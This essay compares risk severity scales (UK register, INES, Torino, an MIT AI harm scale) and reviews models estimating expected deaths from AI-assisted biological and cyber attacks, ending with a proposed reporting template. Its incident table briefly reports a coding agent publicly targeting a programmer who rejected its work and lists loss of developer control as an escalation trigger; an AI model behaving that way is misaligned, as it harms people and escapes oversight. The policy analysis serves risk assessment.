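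Deaths and money are only part of the score. Officials grade each risk from 0 to 5 on seven dimensions: human welfare, behaviour, essential services, the economy, the environment, security, and international relations. They combine the seven grades into one. The 2025 register doesn't explain how, and the rule seems to have changed. In 2015, according to the UK Government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies*, the overall score was the mean of the grades on five dimensions. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across all seven.

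The rule for combining scores can matter more than the bands. Suppose an attack kills 1,500 people but does little other damage, and scores 5, 2, 1, 2, 0, 3 and 1 on the seven dimensions. Taking the mean gives 14 ÷ 7 = 2, which is "limited", while taking the highest score gives 5, which is "catastrophic".

Likelihood has its own five bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. These partly solve the problem Sherman Kent's bands had with rare events. The UK intelligence agencies' standard vocabulary has one phrase, "remote chance", for everything up to 5%, whereas the register splits that range into three.

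However, officials assess malicious risks over two years and all others over five. An attack with a 4% chance over two years scores 3 for likelihood. At the same rate, its chance over five years would be nearly 10%, which would score 4.

Each score describes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version of an event that remains after officials discard highly unlikely ones. Multiplying the scenario's likelihood by its death toll doesn't give the expected deaths from that kind of event, because it leaves out the milder and more extreme versions.

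The register also groups some sensitive risks and plots the average of their scores. If one scenario in a group would kill 5 people and another 1,500, their scores for deaths are 1 and 5. The average score of 3 stands for 41 to 200 deaths, but the average number of deaths is about 750.

The 2025 edition rated larger CBRN attacks catastrophic, medium ones moderate and smaller ones limited. It rated cyberattacks on infrastructure moderate. They were rated only "minor" in 2020, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. A pandemic is also rated catastrophic, and the 2026 edition puts its likelihood at 5–25% over five years. Up to half the population falls ill in the pandemic scenario, which gets the same severity score, 5, as an attack that kills 1,001 people.

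### Nuclear accidents

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES) in 1990. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents", levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and level 0 is for events that don't matter for safety. The designers meant each level to be about ten times as severe as the one below.

At the upper levels this is a real measurement. The scale converts a release of radioactive material into the equivalent amount of iodine-131, in terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity):

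| Level | Name | Release to the air (terabecquerels) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Accident with local consequences | Tens to hundreds |
| 5 | Accident with wider consequences | Hundreds to thousands |
| 6 | Serious accident | Thousands to tens of thousands |
| 7 | Major accident | More than several tens of thousands |

Radiation doses to people, damage inside the plant or the failure of safety systems can also determine an event's level, and the highest of these ratings counts. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is rated level 5 because the reactor core melted, although little radiation escaped. At the lowest levels there is often no release to measure and the rating depends on how many safety systems were still working, so "ten times as severe" is only a loose description there.

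The country where the event happens assigns the rating, and the IAEA only circulates it. That country's government has the most information about the event, but often also the most to lose from a high rating.

Japan's regulator provisionally rated the Fukushima accident level 4 on 12 March 2011, the day after it began. On 15 March the head of France's nuclear safety authority publicly called it a 6. Japan raised three of the reactors to 5 on 18 March and rated the whole accident 7 on 12 April. By then two Japanese agencies had estimated the release at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels, far above the level 7 boundary.

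A move from 4 to 7 is nominally a thousandfold increase, but most of the release had happened in March. Mainly the estimate changed in April, so the early ratings reflected what officials knew more than they reflected the accident itself. That is another reason to print a date and a status beside an AI model's severity label.

Level 7, the top of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, has no upper limit. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, although Chernobyl released about 5.2 million terabecquerels, roughly 8 to 14 times as much as Fukushima. The rating also doesn't measure deaths. Nobody at Fukushima died of acute radiation sickness, and the evacuation contributed to far more deaths than radiation did.

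### Asteroids

The Torino scale grades the danger from an asteroid or comet that might hit the Earth, from 0 to 10. Unlike INES, it grades events that have not happened and probably won't. Richard Binzel, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), devised it, and an international meeting in Turin adopted it in 1999.

Astronomers calculate the probability of a collision and the energy it would release, then plot the pair on a chart divided into numbered zones. An object with at least a 1% chance of hitting scores 3 if it could destroy a locality and 4 if it could devastate a region. Levels 5 to 7 are for more serious threats that are still uncertain, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions with local, regional and global effects respectively. An object too small to get through the atmosphere intact scores 0, even if it is sure to hit.

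One number for both quantities is easy to put in a headline, but it doesn't rank objects by expected deaths. Suppose a level 8 object is certain to kill 10,000 people, and a much larger object has a 10% chance of killing a billion. The larger object has 100 million expected deaths compared with 10,000, but it can rank no higher than 7 until the collision is certain. Reserving the top three numbers for certain collisions makes sense if the scale is meant to help the public decide when to act, but it would be a poor way to divide a research budget.

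In December 2004 the asteroid Apophis reached level 4, the highest rating any object has had, when its estimated chance of hitting Earth in 2029 briefly rose to about 2.7%. Further observations ruled that collision out. Early estimates of an orbit are rough, so the odds of a collision may rise for a while, but they nearly always fall to zero.

The original wording didn't prepare readers for that. Level 1 was for "events meriting careful monitoring" and levels 2 to 4 for "events meriting concern", and astronomers worried that these phrases caused needless alarm. In 2005 they renamed level 1 "normal" and changed the heading for levels 2 to 4 to "meriting attention by astronomers", without moving the boundaries on the chart. They also added to the descriptions that more observations will very likely bring the object down to 0.

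The asteroid 2024 YR4 was a serious test of the new wording. It reached level 3 in January 2025, and its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 peaked at about 3% in February. Within a week it was back at level 0. The press still gave the number plenty of attention, so the rewording can't have removed all the alarm, but anybody who looked up level 3 would have read that a fall to 0 was likely.

### The AI harm scale

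The scale for AI began as a way to sort news reports. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, describes a tool that grades reported incidents on ten kinds of harm. The tool builds on a list of AI harms from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and adds measurable criteria. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* sets out the five levels of the scale for its AI Incident Tracker, from negligible to catastrophic.

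Three of the ten columns are below. The others cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, unequal treatment, civil rights and privacy.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None to minor violations |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation |
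| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million–$100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse |

Level 4 is so wide that it covers both an attack that kills 150 people and one that kills 900,000. The UK register has finer levels in the range where most past disasters fall but does not subdivide the range above 1,000 deaths, so the two scales are nearly complementary.

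Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet assigns the tracker's ratings. It first summarises the reports and lists the harms. A second request then grades each harm without the original commentary, because including it had caused errors. In spot checks, the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points for about 20% of incidents. A two-point difference can change a rating from "severe" to "minor". Disagreement was more common in the columns defined by words than in those defined by numbers, which is consistent with the experiments on "likely" and "high risk".

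Mylius claims only that the levels rank harms within each column, not that a level means the same amount of harm in every column. The scale's next users couldn't keep to this important restriction.

### 272 experts and 24 risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed experts using this scale in three rounds between September and November 2025. It is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level was over five years. Between 34 and 163 experts rated each risk.

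The two risks closest to the subject of capability reports were also the two that experts thought most likely to turn catastrophic:

| Risk | Chance of a catastrophic outcome, no new safeguards | With practical, cost-effective safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Even with the safeguards, each of the 24 risks had an estimated chance of catastrophe of at least 5%. These estimates are very high, and the study acknowledges that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be more worried than other experts, and that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than good general forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but in one case the threshold was 800 million deaths, so the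 figures aren't directly comparable.

The 21% for AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks can reflect financial losses as well as deaths, so multiplying it by a million deaths doesn't give a minimum of 210,000 expected deaths over five years. According to MIT FutureTech, the group that ran the study, experts had to rate a risk that could do several kinds of harm at the highest level any of them reached. Someone who expected cyberattacks to cost $100 billion and kill nobody would also have put those points under "catastrophic". The published averages don't separate deaths from financial losses.

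The instruction also treats the columns as equivalent, which Mylius avoided claiming. The study acknowledges this difficulty, giving the example that "authoritarian lock-in", in the top row, might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The study also averages the level numbers to give a mean severity for each risk, which hides some differences in the chance of catastrophe. Dangerous capabilities and competition both average 3.49 out of 5, although those chances differ by about five percentage points.

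While preparing the survey, the researchers raised the threshold for catastrophic financial loss from $10 billion to $100 billion. Pilot tests had suggested that $10 billion was too low because some AI-related risks already did more damage than that in a year. The researchers left level 4 unchanged, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

### Ten incidents through one set of criteria

A scale matters more once a level triggers something. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, use the MIT scale to help decide when an AI incident needs an international response. An assessor works through eight criteria in order:

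1. Was AI a cause?
2. Is the system in scope?
3. Did the incident involve expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, the theft of a dangerous model's weights, or a developer's loss of control? If so, escalate at once.
4. Is it part of a pattern? If so, judge the related events together.
5. Has any kind of harm reached level 4 or 5? If so, escalate.
6. Does containing it require other countries' help?
7. Would permanent damage in one country affect others?
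8. Was it a near miss that exposes a wider weakness? If so, send an alert.

The third step skips the severity scale because the harm hasn't happened yet. A developer that sees someone copy its model's weights can't know what the thief will do with them, and if it had to wait for confirmed deaths, its warning would come too late.

The team tried the criteria on ten real or alleged incidents:

| Incident | Outcome |
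|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Grok users made non-consensual sexualised images, some of minors, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Psychological harm to people using chatbots | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran fake-news campaigns with generative AI | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network seeded AI training data with disinformation | Escalate |
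| A database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, was left exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| An alleged ricin plot in India, with AI's role unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military use of AI to choose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly failed to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |

Five of the ten therefore called for an international response. But the Grok images and the psychological harm, which regulators had treated as severe, scored only level 3 when the assessors rated each event separately.

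The wording of the scale largely explains this. Under "toxic or malicious content", level 3 covers targeted harassment of thousands of people, and level 4 requires something like a large coordinated attack or mass radicalisation. The Grok users were numerous but lacked the coordination described in level 4. Psychological harm has no column of its own. OpenAI had disclosed that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts, and there were reports of deaths, but a few deaths are level 3 and people at risk don't count as casualties. The scale also doesn't account for whether victims are children. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado, 2026) concludes that severity scales lack adequate categories for manipulation and psychological harm.

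Both cases still ended in escalation, because the fourth step lets assessors add related events together. The paper is inconsistent about whether the combined harm reached level 4. The same team built the criteria, chose the incidents and made the judgements, so the exercise is better at finding gaps than at showing that other assessors would agree.

Gomez and colleagues present level 4 as a middle course between the EU's undefined "serious" and California's high thresholds. Its monetary threshold is lower than California's ($100 million compared with $1 billion), but its threshold for deaths is higher. An incident that killed 60 people would be catastrophic under California law but only level 3 on their scale, so it would not be escalated on severity alone.

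### What the top level means

| Scale | Top level | Where it starts | Does the number include probability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK register, impact | 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths, or tens of billions of pounds | No, a separate score does |
| INES | 7, major accident | A release above several tens of thousands of terabecquerels | No, the event has happened |
| Torino | 10 | A certain collision that could end civilisation | Yes |
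| MIT harm scale | 5, catastrophic | More than a million deaths, or $100 billion | No |

"Catastrophic" starts at 1,000 deaths in the UK register and a million on the MIT scale. Part of the gap is reasonable, since the register covers a country of about 69 million people and the MIT scale covers the world. But the UK threshold is about 14 deaths per million people and the MIT threshold is about 120, which is still roughly eight times as high. An AI-assisted attack that killed 5,000 people in London would be in the top band of the UK register but near the bottom of the fourth band of the MIT scale.

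I doubt the top level has one correct starting point. A national planner wants to know when hospitals and mortuaries will run out of room, while a researcher comparing threats to humanity needs to distinguish thousands of deaths from millions. Adding levels would serve both, provided that "catastrophic" always refers to the same level.

### Why some scales last

INES has been in use since 1990 and the Torino scale since 1999, though neither is especially precise. Long use alone proves little about a scale's quality, as the popularity of CVSS shows. But both scales are tied to a physical quantity that people other than the rater can estimate, which most AI severity labels lack. Other governments could measure Fukushima's radiation, which made a rating of 4 hard to defend. Any observatory with a good enough telescope can check an asteroid's orbit.

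The Torino revision is also a good model for maintaining a scale. The astronomers changed the words but left the boundaries alone, so a 4 from 2004 still means what it did. The UK register has been less consistent, so when a risk's score rises between editions, a reader can't always tell whether the risk grew or the method changed. The register's strengths are institutional, in that a named department owns each risk, outside experts challenge the scores, and emergency planners have to use them. In 2021 the government commissioned an outside review of the method, according to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*.

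The MIT scale is too new to judge. Nobody is required to assign its ratings, and one of its boundaries has already changed by a factor of ten. Its columns for deaths and money are the most usable part for capability reports but, unlike the tracker, those reports must grade attacks that haven't happened. Asteroid warnings also grade events that haven't happened, but astronomers can calculate the chance of a collision from an orbit, and no comparable law connects a model's test score to a death toll.

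## Estimating expected deaths from a capability test

A step-by-step model of an attack can give a rough estimate of the deaths that a test result implies. The analyst splits the attack into factors, such as how many people could carry it out and how many of them would try, estimates each factor with and without AI help, and multiplies the factors together in each case. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this method to biological attacks, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

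### A lone attacker and an epidemic

Righetti, a researcher at the Oxford nonprofit GovAI, considers only people who try to start an epidemic alone or in groups of up to five, outside any state or terrorist organisation. An epidemic here means an outbreak that kills more than 10,000 people. The model leaves out other attackers and other weapons, so its totals are best read as a lower bound on biological risk.

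The scenario begins with two test results. In a randomised trial, AI help raises the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus in a laboratory by 10 percentage points. In a second study, a panel of judges rates the attack plans that such graduates write with AI as "satisfactory". The table gives Righetti's central estimates, with an arrow where AI help changes them.

| Factor | People with PhDs in laboratory biology | Science and engineering graduates | Everyone else |
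|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share who could do the laboratory work | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who could also complete an attack without being stopped | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number who would try each year, per million able to | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Expected attempts per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

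Without AI, for example, 150,000 × 20% × 67% gives about 20,000 capable PhD holders. If 0.3 in every million of them try each year, there are 0.006 attempts a year, or one every 166 years. All three groups together make 0.0081 attempts a year without AI help and 0.057 with it. Righetti gives each attempt a 20% chance of starting an epidemic, so AI help raises the yearly probability of an epidemic from 0.16% to 1.1%. The published figures, which come from simulations that draw each input from a range, are 0.15% and 1.05%.

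Righetti labels the third row of the tables as the share who "would still be caught", but the totals work only if it is the share who get through. One version of the table also has 33% where the others have 26%. Neither error changes the conclusion much, and readers can find them only because the report includes its inputs.

Only about a third of the rise comes directly from the trial result. If laboratory success among graduates went from 1% to 11% and nothing else changed, the central estimates would give a yearly probability of 0.47%. The rest comes from Righetti's judgement that a model this helpful would also double the success of PhD holders, multiply everyone else's by ten, and persuade twice as many people without PhDs to try. The study of attack plans doesn't change any number in the table, because Righetti assumes that AI help with planning roughly offsets the lower ability of newly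 capable people.

The inputs also differ in quality. The number of people comes from US statistics on degrees and wealth, scaled up to the world, and the death toll comes from the record of natural epidemics. The number who would try is much harder to estimate, because public records omit plots that police quietly stopped or plotters abandoned. For one poison, public records imply about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that more than 10 people a year intended to use it.

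### Deaths per epidemic

Righetti's headline is that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase of 12,000. At the US government's figure of about $8.75 million per life, that is worth roughly $100 billion a year. Dividing expected deaths by probability gives the deaths per epidemic:

2,000 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ 1.3 million

14,000 ÷ 0.0105 ≈ 1.3 million

But the model's stated input is 2.5 million deaths per epidemic. The gap is probably because the headline totals are medians, the middle results of the simulations, while 2.5 million is close to a mean. Righetti puts the toll between 100,000 and 10 million and often uses lognormal distributions, which have a long upper tail. A lognormal distribution with that range has a median of 1 million and a mean of about 2.7 million.

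Expected deaths are by definition a mean. If the totals are also roughly lognormal, their mean is about four times their median, and AI help would add around 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. A report that gives expected deaths should therefore specify which average it uses.

The model can separate changes in severity from changes in likelihood. If AI also helped an attacker identify a more dangerous virus, the probability of an epidemic would rise only slightly further, to 1.3% a year, but expected deaths would reach 52,000.

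### What the reviewers estimated

Righetti paid six subject experts and five superforecasters (forecasters with strong track records) to review the model and make their own estimates. Brackets show the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Each figure for the reviewers is the median of their answers.

| | Yearly chance of an epidemic, without AI help | With AI help | Expected deaths a year, without AI help | With AI help |
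|---|---|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |
| All 11 reviewers | 0.1% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) | 2,000 (100–68,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |
| The six experts | 0.2% (0.01–1%) | 0.6% (0.08–4.3%) | 5,000 (58–237,000) | 7,000 (500–550,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but the reviewers had read a draft containing the original estimates and reasoning, so the agreement is weaker support than independent estimates would provide. The medians also don't show how much the reviewers disagreed. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's.

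Uncertainty grows with each step towards harm. The reviewers' ranges span a factor of about 10 for the number of capable people, about 100 for the chance of an epidemic, and about 1,000 for expected deaths.

### Changing one input tenfold

For PhD holders and graduates, Righetti's range for how many people would try runs from about a tenth of the central estimate to ten times it. The table shows how the scenario with AI help changes if this input, or the death toll, is wrong by a factor of ten. The labels come from the UK's National Risk Register, which measures the likelihood of malicious attacks over two years.

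| Change to the model | Expected deaths added per year | Likelihood band | Impact level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12,000 | 3 (1–5%) | 5, catastrophic |
| A tenth as many people try | 1,200 | 2 (0.2–1%) | 5, catastrophic |
| Ten times as many people try | 120,000 | 4 (5–25%) | 5, catastrophic |
| A tenth as many deaths per epidemic | 1,200 | 3 (1–5%) | 5, catastrophic |
| Ten times as many deaths per epidemic | 120,000 | 3 (1–5%) | 5, catastrophic |

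A tenfold error in the number of people who try moves the likelihood by one band, but a tenfold error in the death toll doesn't change the severity level. Tolls of 130,000 and 13 million both fall in the register's top level, which starts at 1,000 deaths and has no upper limit. If levels were based on expected deaths, with each level ten times the last, either error would move the label by one level. Righetti's full range, 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths, would cover three or four levels.

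Righetti also found that the inputs have a larger effect when they rise together. Raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10% left total expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising the share of graduates who attempt an attack to one in a million left them below 33,000. Doing both raised the total above 100,000. An evaluator who tests only whether a model makes an attack easier could therefore badly underestimate the risk if more people also attempt an attack because it is easier.

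### Cyberattacks, measured in money

Cyberattacks happen constantly, so a model of them can start from past losses. Murray and colleagues, a team led by the research group SaferAI, modelled nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. For each, they calculated an expected loss per year by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does.

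One of the nine is ransomware attacks on small companies, in which criminals steal and encrypt a company's data and demand payment. In the table, the first two figures without AI are the paper's central estimates, and the other figures are invented.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 250 |
| Chance of success | 2% | 3% |
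| Damage per success | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected loss per year | $20 million | $54 million |

No factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss is 2.7 times as large. A test that measured only the chance of success would miss most of this increase.

Past data are of limited help. One source counted 493 million ransomware attempts in 2022. Murray and colleagues calculated that this would mean 160,000 attempts per criminal per year if there were about 3,000 criminals, whereas court cases suggested four to six successful attacks per person. The 493 million probably includes every automated scan or phishing email. They settled on an estimate of 200 attempts per group, with a range of 75 to 500. The chance of success is even harder to estimate, because victims often hide attacks and criminals rarely publicise their failures.

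To account for AI, Murray and colleagues asked experts how each factor would change if a model could solve cybersecurity tasks of increasing difficulty. Each person had to make about 50 estimates, so the nine human experts covered only the ransomware example above. For the other eight kinds of attack, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer in the roles of five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked the results.

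In the ransomware example, the AI's estimates of probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70%. Because these differences multiplied, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI's in some comparisons. The UK register's bands for economic cost rise tenfold per level, so choosing human or AI estimators could change the label by a whole level.

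The models of autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine cases. The estimated risk fell in the other two, espionage by leading states and ransomware against large companies. This was partly because the AI estimators gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which cut off the upper tail and lowered the mean. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

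They also calculated a considerably higher risk from a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in the two benchmarks they used. That calculation may now be more relevant than the one for 2025, since GPT-6 Astra has a perfect score on a different test of exploiting software flaws. The estimates probably overstate losses by assuming that attackers can get around all safeguards and that defenders don't improve. They also exclude deaths, even for attacks on power and water systems. At Righetti's $8.75 million per life, a loss of $1 billion would be equivalent to about 114 deaths, but a report should still list deaths and money separately.

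### What a laboratory trial found

The biological scenario assumes that AI help raises the share of graduates who can do the laboratory work by 10 percentage points. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this with 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Righetti was one of the trial's two senior authors.

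The participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Half of them, chosen at random, had only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other half also had leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters turned off. Staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

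Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A standard calculation from these counts gives a range for the true effect of AI, from lowering the completion rate by about 10 percentage points to raising it by about 7. The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not produce the 10-point rise in Righetti's scenario, at least for users like these.

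But the trial can't rule out a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did get further on average, and more people completed the step in the AI group than in the internet group for 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.35.

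If AI multiplied everyone's laboratory success by that estimate of 1.32, the epidemic model's expected deaths would rise by 640 a year, from 2,000 to 2,640. At the ends of the estimate's range, the change would be 620 fewer deaths or 2,700 more. This is a generous use of the trial, because it assumes that AI helps PhD holders as much as novices.

The estimate also depends heavily on the choice of test. One of the models available to the AI group, Claude Opus 4, had raised scores 2.53-fold in Anthropic's trial of written plans. An evaluator who used that figure for laboratory success would estimate about 3,100 additional expected deaths a year instead of 640.

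### Does the result still hold?

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst case for the most advanced AI. Some of the obstacles participants faced have probably eased since. The models often recommended the wrong materials for one of the tasks, and newer tools built for biology make fewer such errors. Many participants also used AI poorly. For example, 40% of those with access never uploaded a photograph of their work for the model to examine.

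Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. Using AI more didn't predict success on the one task where the researchers could test this. A model with more knowledge of biology won't necessarily fix either problem, although one that uses a camera to spot and correct mistakes might.

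The trial also gave participants a working laboratory and most of their supplies, which a real attacker would have to obtain. So it measures only one factor in the epidemic model, and only for AI models that were more than a year old by late 2026. The 2025 result is useful as a baseline for new trials but is weak evidence that current AI models are safe.

### Should an estimate decide a release?

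*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) proposes sorting AI models into tiers by expected harm, with the safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. The memo came out of discussions that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative organised among experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Where analysts can model a risk, a tier would be defined numerically, for example as an X% chance of Y deaths. The memo's main example is cybersecurity, where there are years of incident data and small AI-assisted attacks will probably give warning of larger ones. Where the uncertainty is too great, companies would use descriptions of scenarios instead, or capability tests if those don't work either.

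The main argument for numerical tiers is that they show how much a safeguard achieves. Suppose a model would add 12,000 expected deaths a year without a filter, and the filter stops 90% of the people who would misuse the model. The filter cuts expected deaths to 1,200, and a regulator with a limit of 1,000 would ask for more safeguards. A capability threshold can't support this calculation, because the model has the same abilities with or without the filter.

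In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, Schuett, Williams and colleagues disagree with using the estimate this way. They are GovAI researchers, commenting in their own names on draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST. The draft recommended that developers compare a model's estimated risk with a risk threshold before deploying it. The researchers argue that the estimates are still too unreliable to determine whether a model is released, though they could be one input among several. Following a 2024 paper by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, they would use risk thresholds mainly to choose capability thresholds, which companies would then apply to each model. They accept that risk thresholds are more principled, but argue that evaluators can measure capabilities more reliably.

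For example, on the epidemic model's central estimates, each additional percentage point of graduates who succeed in the laboratory adds about 400 expected deaths a year if nothing else changes. If a government decided that an AI model may add at most 1,000 expected deaths a year, the capability threshold would be a rise of about 2.4 percentage points in the graduates' success rate. A developer would then only have to run a trial and compare the measured rise with that threshold.

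The threshold still depends on an uncertain guess about how many people would try an attack, and a reader may not notice this. The threshold should be 0.24 points if ten times as many people would try as assumed, and 24 points if only a tenth as many would.

Capability thresholds can also be hard to measure. If about 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 2,000 participants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 2.4 percentage points. The trial by Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each. A developer would probably have to rely on cheaper tests, and would again have to work out how those tests' scores relate to real attacks.

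### The charge of false precision

Murray and colleagues defend numerical estimates against the criticism that such estimates make guesswork look like measurement. They argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, which a word such as "high" does not. Righetti's survey supports this, since the reviewers disagreed about particular inputs. Caputo and colleagues also propose adding a safety margin to each tier, so that a borderline model goes into the stricter one. The margin would be wider where measurements are poorer and where the possible harm is greater.

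A safety margin works only if the range of estimates is fairly narrow. The epidemic model's upper estimate with AI help is 305,000 expected deaths a year, more than 20 times its central estimate. A margin wide enough to cover the upper estimate would put almost any AI model with some biological ability in the top tier. The tier would reflect mostly what analysts don't know, as a "Critical" label does when a company uses it because it can't rule that level out.

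Schuett and colleagues suggest a simpler approach, which keeps the uncertain estimate out of the final decision. Experts can then argue about the estimate once, in public, instead of under pressure before each release. But this works only if someone publishes the estimate behind the capability threshold, and the major AI companies have mostly not done so for their own thresholds.

Both sides want companies to estimate risk, and Schuett also co-wrote the Oxford memo. They disagree about whether a number should decide a release while the estimates are this poor, and the answer could depend on the kind of number. If Righetti's estimate of how many people would try, or how many would die, is off by a factor of ten, so are the yearly totals, but AI help still multiplies the risk by seven. Because the ratio depends on fewer guesses than the totals do, it is better suited to comparing two models,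 or the same model with and without a safeguard. But a limit on expected deaths still requires the totals.

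## A common report for biological and cyber findings

An official can't calculate expected deaths, or even how much a model multiplies them, without knowing who could misuse the model, how much it would help them, how often they would try and what would follow. Existing documents cover most of these inputs, but none covers them all. The fourteen fields below would cover them all for both biological and cyber findings.

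### Fourteen fields

Several of the fields come from NIST's AI 800-1, the guidance on misuse that Schuett and colleagues commented on. In the second draft, from January 2025, NIST recommends that developers write a "threat profile" for each way someone might misuse a model. The profile identifies the attacker, the chain of tasks that leads to harm, how the model affects each task, and the harm itself. Developers then estimate the likelihood and impact of each threat relative to what attackers could do with existing tools.

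NIST revised the guidance after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft, and closed a second consultation in March 2025. The latest entry in Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, from the same month, lists NIST as processing the comments.

The field on testers draws on AEF-1, published in December 2025 by the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The *Governance* page of Transluce, the nonprofit that chairs the forum, describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. According to SecureBio's summary, it covers an evaluator's access, conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, openness about methods and handling of sensitive information.

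| Field | What the reporter enters | Where a version of it already exists |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and version | The exact version tested | 2024 proposal, STREAM |
| 2. Tester and access | Who ran the test, for how long, with what access and what ties to the developer | AEF-1, NIST draft |
| 3. Safeguards | On, off or both | STREAM, NIST draft |
| 4. Actor helped | Skills, money and size of group | Company frameworks, STREAM, NIST draft |
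| 5. Baseline | One fixed, and one using the best tools now available | Company frameworks, STREAM, California law |
| 6. Result | What the test measured, the score and its uncertainty | STREAM |
| 7. Uplift | The difference from each baseline | Company frameworks, risk models |
| 8. Steps still needed | What an attacker must do that the test didn't cover | NIST draft, epidemic model |
| 9. Ease and scale | How many attempts a year, and how many would succeed | 2024 proposal, SSVC, risk models |
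| 10. Harm if it succeeds | Deaths, injuries and money, each with a range | State laws, UK register, MIT scale |
| 11. Defensive value | Who could use the ability for protection | None |
| 12. Time until others have it | A range in months | None |
| 13. Confidence | How sure the reporter is of each main estimate | STREAM, in part |
| 14. Action requested | What the recipient should do, and by when | SSVC, in part |

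The two gaps are defensive value and the time until others have the capability. Anthropic's Risk Reports must weigh benefits against risks, but for the company's models as a whole rather than for one finding. The biodesign scenario in the 2024 proposal depended on a forecast that other groups would have a similar tool within 6 to 12 months, but the proposal's list of required information doesn't include such forecasts. STREAM requires a forecast of how much the tested model may improve, but not of when others will have the capability.

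To decide whether to restrict a model, an official needs to know how much defenders rely on it and how soon competitors will match it. Restricting a model that defenders rely on could do more harm than good. And if competitors will have the same ability in three months, a delay can't keep it from attackers for much longer than that.

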